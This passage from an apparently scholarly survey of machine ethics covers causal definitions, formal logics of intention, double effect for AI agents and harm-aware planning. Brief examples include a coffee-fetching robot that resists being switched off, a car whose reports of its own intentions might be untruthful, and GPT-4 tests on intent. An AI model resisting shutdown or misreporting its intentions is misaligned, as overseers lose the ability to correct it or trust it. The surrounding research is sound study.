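Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) later extended this separation into a general framework in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, which aimed to represent any number of ethical theories in a standard form. The framework has four kinds of model. An action model derives what happens, and a causal model derives what the agent is responsible for. The other two are models of the good and the right. The same researchers explain in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation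 d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* that a theory of the good determines which states of affairs are valuable, and a theory of the right determines which actions are permissible. A modeller can therefore switch from double effect to utilitarianism without rewriting the description of the trolley problem.

In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), the same researchers brought back counterfactuals to supplement the chain of events. Their program can compare a scenario with other versions to determine whether the outcome would still have occurred if the agent had acted differently, whether anything else could have produced it, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent made it unavoidable.

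### From declared effects to actual causes

A weakness of the 2015 program's first causal rule is that it can count an event as the cause of a fact even when the event changed nothing. The rule requires only that the modeller listed the fact among the event's effects and that the fact holds afterwards. If someone presses a light switch when the light is already on, the rule counts that person as a cause of the light being on.

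The causal links also don't record when events happen. Suppose a host turns on a lamp, a guest reads by it, and the host turns it off. Later a neighbour turns it on again. The neighbour caused the lamp to be on, and reading requires the lamp to be on, so under the rules the neighbour would be a cause of reading that had already finished.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, gave a more careful definition. The group included Bourgne and Ganascia, and its work continued the earlier framework. They first distinguish an event's declared effects from its actual effects. If *E* is a set of events that occur in state *L*, and eff(*e*) is the list of declared effects of event *e*, then

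actualEff(*E*, *L*) = {*l* : *l* ∈ eff(*e*) for some *e* ∈ *E*, and *l* ∉ *L*}.

An event's actual effects are only the facts that were not already true before it. An event directly causes a fact at a given time if it made the fact true and the fact has stayed true up to that time.

For more complicated results, they use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. The condition need not have been necessary for the result itself, because another sufficient set may also have been present.

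Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate this with two factories on a lake, one making loudspeakers and the other making life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's treatment plant is broken, so waste water from either factory is enough to push pollution above what the local water plant can handle. A village then loses its drinking water.

| Timing | Causes by the but-for test | Causes by the NESS test |
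|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker factory starts first | Neither factory | Loudspeaker factory |
| Both start together | Neither factory | Both factories |

In the first case, the pollution is already above the limit when the medicine factory's waste arrives, so that discharge doesn't actually cause the limit to be exceeded. The 2015 rule would also have counted the medicine factory as a cause, because exceeding the limit is a declared effect of its discharge. In the second case, the program works backwards from the lost water to the failure of the water plant, then to the discharge, and finally to both factories' decisions and the broken treatment plant. It stops at an agent's decision because only automatic events have triggers that it can trace.

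They wrote the definition as a logic program and proved that the program is sound and complete, meaning that it derives every cause that fits the definition and no others. The proof requires results to be written as a list of alternatives, none of them redundant, and assumes that time advances in steps and that events have deterministic outcomes. A wrong verdict must therefore come from the modeller's input or from the definition itself, which the proof does not show to be right.

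Sarmiento and colleagues argue that causation should stay separate from responsibility. Two factories may both cause a harm, but it may matter morally that one makes medicine or that only one had permission to discharge waste. They also warn against attributing to an agent every difference between the states before and after its action. If a hitman shoots someone on the track before the trolley turns, that method would attribute the death to the person at the switch.

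The 2022 definition does not yet cover prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues left for future work. The program therefore cannot derive that a crash on the footbridge track saves the five, although the older, cruder program could.

A better theory of causes also does not settle what counts as a means. In the man-in-front case, suppose the man is heavy enough to slow the trolley before it reaches the object behind him. By the NESS test, hitting him causes the trolley to slow, so a system that treated every harmful cause of a good result as a means would forbid throwing the switch. The but-for test, like the deletion test, counts hitting him as a side effect, as most people do in this case, but the but-for test fails when two countries bomb together.

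## Formal definitions of what a machine intends, 2017 to 2024

The tests in the last section show what a harm contributes to a goal, but the modeller still has to specify the goal. HERA's causal agency models, for example, include a hand-written list of the agent's intentions. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers proposed three ways for a program to infer those intentions from other information, such as the agent's duties, its beliefs and the outcomes it values. These methods faced a problem that philosophers and computer scientists had been studying since the 1980s.

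### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions differ from desires. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his view, a desire describes a state the agent may prefer, while an intention commits the agent to a course of action and limits the options it considers later. An agent with an intention has to find a way to carry it out. The intention also rules out conflicting intentions and leads the agent to check whether an attempt worked and perhaps try again.

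Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned this account into a logic. Its central idea is the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent *x* has φ as a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- CHOOSE(*x*, LATER φ): φ comes true later in every future the agent has chosen.
- BEL(*x*, ¬φ): the agent believes that φ is not true yet.
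- BEFORE(BEL(*x*, φ) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER φ)): the agent keeps to this choice until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

To intend φ is to have the persistent goal of doing something that brings φ about, in the belief that it will. A case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the belief is needed. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him in that way.

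A harder requirement for a logic of intention is that it must let an agent foresee a result without intending it. In Bratman's example, a woman goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled and is sure that it will hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, and if it never came she would not ask the dentist to cause some. If foreseeing a result meant intending it, the bystander in the trolley problem would intend the death on the side track, and the doctrine of double effect would forbid throwing the switch as well as pushing the man off the footbridge.

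Cohen and Levesque's logic allows a woman to intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain, but Creel and colleagues concede that it does so "for the wrong reasons". An agent can choose only futures that it believes possible, so if the woman is sure that fillings hurt, every future she chooses contains the pain. The pain is then a persistent goal unless she would drop it early, for instance on learning that the dentist has an anaesthetic. If she stays sure until the drilling starts, the pain meets all three conditions for a persistent goal. The formula does not represent the fact that the pain does nothing to fill the tooth.

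Logicians are still working on formal definitions of intention. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a recent replacement also attributes too many intentions to agents, because an agent can intend one thing without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. The paper proposes a new logic with a sound and complete set of axioms.

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh found other faults, including that an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it cannot have the goal of having done what it believes it has just done. Creel and colleagues fixed this by tying each intended action to an expected outcome, so that a lumberjack intends the second chop to cut deeper than the first. Creel (2005), in a thesis with the same title, notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for people designing agents, not as a logic for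 the agents to reason with. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), none of the later logics of belief, desire and intention adopted their definition. Those logics treat intention as a basic notion, so the modeller has to state what the agent intends.

### Double effect in a logic of belief and obligation

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) also used a basic operator for intention, but they let the program derive some intentions from duties. Their deontic cognitive event calculus adds operators for mental states and obligations to the event calculus, which Berreby and colleagues had used for the trolley cases. The formula **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* intends φ at time *t*. Similar operators cover knowledge (**K**), belief (**B**) and desire (**D**), and **O** covers obligation.

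They argued that the earlier logic programs could not represent mental states reliably. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, and Moe owns the knife. Ordinary logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if the detective does not know who owns it. The new operators block that replacement.

In their trolley cases, two people are on the main track instead of five. If the agent knows its situation, and both has and believes it has a duty to save the two, the calculus derives that it intends to save them. An action then complies with double effect if four conditions hold, where Γ is everything the program knows and ⊢ means "proves":

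- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit, added up to a chosen time horizon, is above a threshold γ.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect. In symbols, Γ ⊢ **I**(*a*, *t*, good) and Γ ⊬ **I**(*a*, *t*, bad).
- No bad effect is a means to a good one. In symbols, Γ ⊢ ¬(bad ▷ good).

They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it for later because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

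They define a means using the relation ▷. An effect *f* is a means to a later effect *g* if both occur, but *g* no longer occurs once we delete from Γ every formula that mentions an object involved in *f*. On the footbridge, deleting the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death is a means and the push fails the fourth condition. In the bystander case, the switch still diverts the trolley after the man on the side track is deleted, so his death is not a means. The test closely resembles the one Thomson considered for the loop case.

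Each model contains fewer than 40 formulas, and the program checked the fourth condition in half a second or less. The push meets the other three conditions. As far as the program can derive, the agent who pushes the man intends only that the two people live, so the intention operator does not distinguish the cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. Dropping the fourth condition to get that principle would make the program permit the push, though Kamm's version forbids it.

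Deleting whole objects is a crude test, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that it becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same object. For example, if a drug cures a patient but gives her a rash, deleting the patient also deletes the cure, so the rash would count as a means to the cure.

The relation also misses combinations of actions, for the same reason that the but-for test fails when two countries bomb together. If an agent pushes two men onto the track and either could stop the trolley alone, neither death counts as a means. A simpler version for planning systems misses even more, because it counts an effect as a means only if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good result. A push is a single action, so nothing would count as a means under that version.

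Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to check systems that other people had built. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first complies with double effect, so a checker needs access to each car's intentions. The checker could not infer these from utilities alone, since winning a million dollars has high utility but most people do not intend to win it. A car could report its intentions, but the checker would have to trust it to do so truthfully.

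Later papers extended the calculus. *Strength Factors* (2017) developed a way to represent uncertainty, and *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketched an algorithm to automate more of the proofs.

### Intentions from choices in a causal model

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) derive an agent's intentions from its utilities, probabilities and a causal model. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

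More precisely, let *O* be a set of variables, such as whether a certain person dies. An agent that does *a* intends to affect *O* if *O* belongs to some set *O*′ for which

E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ max E[*u*(*a*′, with *O*′ fixed as *a* would leave it)],

and no smaller part of *O*′ passes the same test. The maximum is over a chosen set of alternative actions *a*′. In other words, once someone guarantees the results in *O*′, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*.

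This test guarantees a result instead of removing it, as the earlier tests did, which solves the problem of the two men. If the first man's body were certain to be on the track, the agent would have no need to push anyone, so the agent intends the trolley to hit him. The same reasoning applies to the second man.

The larger set *O*′ covers cases where an agent has several motives. Suppose Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he gains only from Rufus's death, he would have no reason to plant the bomb if that death were guaranteed anyway, so he intends to kill Rufus and not Sibella. If he gains from both deaths, and either would be reason enough, he would still plant the bomb if only one were guaranteed. He would stop only if both were guaranteed, so he intends both.

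A second step identifies which result the agent intends. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the agent intends the best of the results it considers possible.

Whether the definition counts a result as intended depends on which alternatives and variables the modeller includes. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. If a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job, the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job, even though she values it as much as the grades. If the modeller adds a variable for her sense of accomplishment, the definition implies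 that she does intend to get the job.

They also define a degree of blameworthiness. Let δ be how much more likely the bad outcome is under action *a* than under an alternative *a*′, or zero if it is no more likely. If *c* is the cost of an action to the agent, the degree relative to *a*′ is

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*.

The overall degree is the highest value among the alternatives. The number *N* must be larger than any action's cost, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. Suppose six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot help five of them but cuts the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. If pulling it costs nothing, an agent who does nothing has a degree of 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling it would kill the agent, the degree for the sixth death is lower.

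This calculation of blameworthiness uses only probabilities from before the act, so an agent could use it when deciding. Blameworthiness is separate from intention. A bystander who throws the switch is fully blameworthy for the one death but does not intend it. Suppose instead that Jones poisons Smith, and that someone would certainly have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if he had not. Jones intends the death, but his degree of blameworthiness is 0 because Smith would have died either way.

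### Intentions as reasons for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the second step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. For example, a program that recommends videos might get utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program even more utility. Because this is the best possible result, the definition implies that the program intends it, although nothing the program does can make the user fall asleep.

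Ward and colleagues therefore define intention for particular outcomes in particular settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. They use a causal influence model, which divides variables into decisions, utilities and everything else. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set *Y* for which some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

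E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with *Y* fixed as π would leave it in settings *W*].

Neither *Y* nor *W* may contain anything unnecessary. The setting in which the user falls asleep is unnecessary because the result is the same whatever the program recommends, so the program does not intend that result.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The definition also covers means, so a robot that has to fetch coffee, and must resist being switched off to do so, intends to resist.

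They proved that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They also proved a graphical criterion. An agent can intend an outcome *O* only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from its decision *D* through *O* to a utility *U*:

*D* → … → *O* → … → *U*

An agent can intend *O* only if the diagram has such a path, but the path shows only that the agent would intend *O* for some choice of numbers. This limits its use in moral cases. An agent that cares about people gives each death a negative utility, so every death it could cause lies on such a path, including the death on the side track. Only the full calculation can show that the agent does not intend that death.

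### Testing for intention from outside

The calculation requires the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to read from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must always choose the best policy, however the observer changes the situation, and it must leave the alternative policy only for one that is strictly better.

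Researchers applied a formal definition of intention to agents that others had trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

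They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding to the prompt a sentence that made an outcome certain.

| Situation | Outcome made certain | What GPT-4 did | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about taking aspirin | An ambulance is coming | Recommended aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | Yes |
| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting | Yes |
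| Same task | The user says "apple" | Went on hinting at bananas | No |
| A user wants French instructions for making an explosive translated | The user already knows how to make it | Refused, having translated them before | Yes, on a simple reading |

The last result shows a weakness in the method. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Either way, the sentence did more than make an outcome certain, because any addition to a prompt also gives the model information. A changed answer therefore may not reveal the reason for the first one. Ward and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, and they had to judge for themselves whether an answer had changed in meaning.

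Work published in 2025 widened the range of machines that might have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes its act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require planning, so a system that has learned from rewards which actions to take might intend a harm without ever having worked out what would follow from its actions. The paper concedes, however, that calling what the system has learned a "belief" may be a stretch. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that defines intention for agents facing uncertain outcomes, describes consensus on a definition as an open problem.

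### The man's body and the man's death

All three definitions apply to the man on the footbridge. Suppose each death, including his, is worth −1, so pushing him gives a total of −1. If he were certain to die anyway, not pushing him would leave six people dead, for a total of −6. The agent would still have a reason to push, so by the causal definitions it does not intend his death. If his body were certain to block the track anyway, not pushing would also give −1, and the agent would have no reason to push, so it does intend the trolley to hit him.

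| Definition | Question about the man's death | Bystander | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Does the rescue still work if we delete the man? | Side effect | Means |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | If he were certain to die anyway, would another action be as good? | Not intended | Not intended |
| Ward and colleagues | If he were certain to die anyway, would another policy be as good? | Not intended | Not intended |

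This is the problem of closeness, which also affected the plan model by Lindner and colleagues. The agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley and doesn't need his death, but few people would accept "I only meant to stop the trolley with him" as a defence. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over.

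Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the verdict in the loop case depends on the choice of variables. If one variable stands for both "the trolley hits the man" and "he dies", the agent intends his death. They suggest using a single variable if the agent cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. The verdict would then depend on how vividly the agent can imagine an unlikely escape. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this problem by deleting the man himself, but the same method would lead them to count the patient's rash as a means to her cure.

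Some philosophers accept the narrow result. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* quotes a test that supports them, under which an agent intends an effect if the agent would see the action as a failure without it. By this test, the person who pushes the man does not intend to harm him, because the push would have been a complete success if the man had stopped the trolley and walked away unhurt. Anyone who takes this view needs a reason other than double effect to forbid the push.

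Others count a harm as intended if it is close enough to what the agent intends, but they must then specify how close it has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a pair of cases from traditional Catholic teaching. Doctors may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the fetus will die, but they may not perform an abortion to save her life. Critics reply that the death seems equally close to the doctor's means in both cases, so the doctor intends it in both or in neither.

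Quinn's proposal avoids measuring closeness by testing whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that harms him. A program could apply this test by using the causal definitions to find what the agent intends and then checking whether any of it involves a person whom it harms. The agent on the footbridge intends the trolley to hit the man, which kills him, whereas the agent in the bystander case intends nothing that involves the man. The model would need to record whom each variable concerns, and HERA's models do not.

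Quinn's test also covers some acts that people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others deliberately involves himself in what kills him. Defenders of double effect have traditionally said that he only foresees his death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm, so we should say the same of the soldier who jumps. Quinn held that harming people in this way needs a greater benefit to justify it, but he did not ban it absolutely. His principle can therefore permit the soldier's act, or a dentist hurting a patient to find the bad tooth.

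*What have I done?* argues that what we intend depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. It rejects foresight, probability and closeness as criteria for intention. On this view, pushing a man in front of a trolley could count as killing him, whatever the agent privately hopes. To work out intentions, a machine would then need to know how people describe actions as well as have a causal model.

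Those descriptions may already contain a moral judgement. The encyclopedia cites research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. In its example, an agent turns a trolley onto a side track, where it kills a workman. Someone might say the agent intended the death if the aim was to spare a rare wildflower, but not if the aim was to save five people, though the causal structure is the same. If a machine learned from such answers which effects are intended, and then used double effect to decide which acts are wrong, its decisions would partly repeat the moral judgements already in those answers.

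### Whether intention affects permissibility

A definition of intention helps us judge acts only if intention affects what is permissible. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman pointed out that we can distinguish intended means from expected side effects without supposing that the distinction carries much moral weight.

Thomson argued that an agent's intention does not affect whether an act is permissible. Suppose two doctors each have a dying patient in severe pain, and the only effective drug may shorten the patient's life. One doctor wants to relieve the pain, while the other hopes for an early death because of an inheritance. Thomson argued that if the first may give the drug, so may the second, since otherwise the second patient would have to go without relief because of a fault in the doctor's character. On this view, an agent deciding what to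 do should examine the patient's condition and the drug's effects, not its own motives.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained why the opposite view is tempting. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided, and he held that intention matters mainly for criticism. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) describes how Scanlon separates an act's permissibility from its meaning and from the blame it deserves. The second doctor's act is permissible, but it means something different to the patient, and we may blame the doctor for it. Wołk considers this a workable alternative to double effect but suggests that Scanlon may overlook how useful the doctrine is in some dilemmas.

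Some defenders of double effect reply that the principle concerns whether anyone could justify the act without relying on the harm as a means, not one person's state of mind. On this reading, both doctors may give the drug, because pain relief justifies it. Nobody may push the man off the footbridge, because every justification for the push depends on using him.

Others argue that the agent's actual intention matters. An employer with several equally good applicants may reject any of them, but it seems wrong to reject one because of race. Intentions also affect what an agent does next. Bratman imagined that moving troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the children whom the terror bomber plans to kill. The terror bomber then has a reason not to move the troops, while a bomber aiming at a factory does not. Thomson and Scanlon could answer that keeping the troops in place is a further act,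 which we can judge separately.

Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander as well, arguing in 2008, according to the encyclopedia, that it would be wrong to throw the switch. If she was right, there is no difference in permissibility between the bystander and footbridge cases for double effect to explain.

Most programs that apply double effect fit the impersonal reading, because they examine how a plan works and cannot tell one agent's motives from another's. They would therefore miss the difference between the two self-driving cars. On Thomson's view, either car may hit the dog to spare the human, and the second car's liking for killing dogs is a defect in the car, not a reason against the act. Its designers would still want to know about the defect, because the car might swerve to hit a dog on an empty road.

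## Judging whole plans, 2018 to 2025

Most of the programs described so far judge a single act, such as pulling a lever. Robots usually carry out plans with many steps, and judging each step alone can give the wrong answer about the plan. In the smart-home example, the home must turn on the lights before it can get people out of a fire at night. Turning on the lights has a value of −1 and makes nobody safe, and telling people to leave a dark house achieves nothing, so an agent that weighed the two steps separately would take neither. Lindner and colleagues point out that a utilitarian who judged step by step could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain. An agent that judges each step alone can also approve a harmful plan, since pushing a crate onto a railway line harms nobody until a train comes.

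### Forerunners in planning

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, added rules against harm to an ordinary planner. In one of their examples, a software agent has to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. A user can prevent this with a `dont-disturb` constraint, such as requiring that every file either still exists or is on a backup tape. If a file meets this condition at the start, it must still meet it after every step. The agent doesn't have to repair existing breaches.

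Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If an effect would break one, the planner has four possible responses:

- It can ignore the problem if the effect was already true at the start.
- If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can plan to make that condition false.
- It can satisfy the constraint in another way, here by copying the file to tape.
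- It can give up the action and look for another.

For a document that exists and has no backup, only the last two are available.

A weaker constraint, `restore`, has to hold only at the end of the plan, so the agent may uncompress a file if it compresses it again afterwards. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides the user's orders, and the orders override `restore`. Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to utilities because finding the best plan can mean examining every plan, whereas their planner can stop at the first acceptable one. They also assumed that nothing changes unless the agent acts, so their model cannot represent a runaway trolley.

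*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft and may break an ethical rule if every alternative is worse. The agent normally uses ready-made plans that follow the rules of the air, and requests more from an outside planner only when those run out or fail. The planner lists the ethical concerns that each new plan might violate. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that level of seriousness, then compares less serious violations in the same way.

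In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | Risks, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging itself (1); hitting the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damaging itself (1); hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. But the published program ranks the same four concerns in reverse order, with 4 for the aircraft's own safety and 1 for the manned aircraft. Under the published definition, that program would steer straight at the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, since the program for the next example gives the highest number to hitting an aircraft.

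The ranking doesn't account for how likely or severe a violation is, so a tiny risk of hitting a person outweighs certain damage to any number of runway lights. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) showed in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that a model checker can prove that such an agent chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical. Its beliefs include the planner's list of risks, which in the prototype came from code written by hand for each scenario. Lindner and colleagues add that the ranking doesn't distinguish harm used as a means from other harm.

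### Actions, outside events and values

Lindner and colleagues define a planning task as Π = ⟨*V*, *A*, *s*₀, *s*⋆⟩, where *V* is the set of variables, *A* the set of actions, *s*₀ the starting state and *s*⋆ the goal. Some of the actions are the agent's, including an empty action that does nothing. The rest are outside events that happen at fixed times if their preconditions hold then.

A utility function *u* gives a number to each fact and to each of the agent's actions. An action's number need not depend on its effects, so a modeller can treat pushing people as bad whatever follows. The value of a plan is the sum of the values of all the facts in its final state *s*ₙ:

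*u*(*s*ₙ) = Σ *u*(*v* = *d*), for every fact *v* = *d* that is true in *s*ₙ.

As before, acting in either trolley case leads to a final state worth 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth −4. The push also has a value of −1 as an action, but the total does not include it.

Several of the principles depend on what would have happened without part of the plan. To compute this, the program removes that part and runs the plan again, skipping any later action whose precondition no longer holds.

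### Six principles for plans

Each principle permits a plan under a different condition:

- Deontological: none of the plan's actions has a negative value.
- Utilitarian: the agent could not have reached a state with a higher value.
- Do-no-harm: every harm in the final state would still be there whichever of its actions the agent left out.
- Asimovian: no other plan would have avoided any of the harms in the final state.
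- Do-no-instrumental-harm: no harm in the final state is a means to the goal.
- Double effect: the plan satisfies the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a value above zero.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Leave the lever | Push the man | Leave the man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
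| Utilitarian | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

The Asimovian principle permits nothing in either case because, whatever the agent does, someone dies who would have lived if it had chosen the other option. Lindner and colleagues proved that do-no-harm permits every plan that the Asimovian principle permits.

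Lindner and colleagues give no verdicts on doing nothing under the deontological, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect principles, so those entries come from applying the definitions literally. Doing nothing fails the double effect principle because the final state is worth −4, so under that principle the person on the footbridge has no permissible option. They probably did not intend this, since their definition concerns plans that reach the goal, and doing nothing does not save the five.

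In the 2018 workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues also note that three of the principles forbid the push for different reasons. The deontological principle forbids it because it is bad in itself, do-no-harm because it causes a death, and do-no-instrumental-harm because it uses that death as a means. A planner could give the explanation that matches its principle.

The utilitarian principle permits a plan only if its final state is at least as good as every other state the agent could have reached, including states unrelated to the goal. If a robot makes tea as requested but could also have watered the plants, the plan to make only tea is impermissible whenever the modeller has given watered plants a positive value.

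### Leaving out parts of a plan

To apply do-no-harm, the program checks every way of leaving out some or all of the plan's actions. Suppose a harm exists at the start, the agent's first action removes it, and the second brings it back. The harm would also have remained if the agent had done nothing, but leaving out only the second action would have ended it, so the plan is impermissible. Weld and Etzioni's constraints would allow the plan because the harm existed at the start.

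This test can also hold an agent responsible for a harm that it failed to prevent. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built a planner for do-no-harm plans and tried it on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto goal squares. In one example, a crate is on a railway track, and a train is due at time 3. The player walks past this crate and pushes a different one onto the goal in three moves. The train would have crashed even if the player had stayed still. But without the first move, the other two would push the crate on the track out of the way. The crash therefore counts as avoidable harm, and do-no-harm forbids the plan, though it permits doing nothing.

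Benninger treats this verdict as correct, and the planner instead finds a five-move solution that clears the track. Most people would agree that the player should clear the track, but the principle gives that result only because of where the crates happen to be. The principle is also supposed to forbid causing harm, not to require rescues.

Benninger also gave the planner four puzzles with cats that the player could crush and trains that crates could derail. An ordinary planner found the shortest solution each time, which caused a crash in one puzzle and killed a cat in each of the other three.

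| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Do-no-harm solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 moves | 10 moves |
| 2 | 7 moves | 9 moves |
| 3 | 5 moves | 22 moves |
| 4 | 5 moves | 22 moves |

Puzzles 2 and 4 also contained a crash that no plan could prevent, but the planner still found a permissible solution. The puzzles did not fully test the definition. Each move specified its start and end squares, so leaving out one move usually made the later ones impossible. As Benninger explains, a planner can then overlook avoidable harm and permit a plan that it should reject.

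### Which effects are means?

The deletion test for a means removes an effect instead of an action, and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal.

A tea-serving robot shows why the program has to run the plan again. The robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simpler rule for planning systems, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice getting tea, because the robot can serve Bob only if he wants tea, and it serves Alice after him. But if the program deletes Bob's wish and runs the plan again, the robot skips Bob and still serves Alice, so his wish is a means only to his own tea.

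If several actions have the same effect, the program must choose which of them to delete it from. Suppose a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Either light is enough, so the object stays visible unless the program deletes the illumination from both actions. The simple but-for test failed on this same problem of two sufficient causes.

Always deleting every occurrence of an action would not work either. Lindner and colleagues imagine a switch that toggles a light. If a plan includes two presses, the light ends as it began. Deleting both presses gives the same result, but deleting only one leaves the light in the opposite state. The program therefore has to try every combination of occurrences, which takes a lot of computation for long plans.

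Deleting actions and deleting effects can lead to opposite verdicts. Lindner and colleagues constructed a plan that satisfies do-no-harm but violates do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the second principle is meant to be more lenient. The plan's only action makes a neutral fact *p* and a harmful fact *h* true, both of which were false before. An outside event then achieves the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false, and it makes *h* true in any case.

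| Version of the plan | *p* and *h* before the event | Goal achieved? | Harm at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Both true | Yes | Yes |
| With *h* deleted from the action's effects | Only *p* true | No | Yes |
| With the action left out | Both false | Yes | Yes |

The harm *h* would occur even without the action, so do-no-harm permits the plan. But deleting *h* from the action's effects makes the goal fail, so the harm is a means to the goal and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the plan. Since the goal would have come about even if the agent had done nothing, a fact can be a means within a plan even when the plan is pointless.

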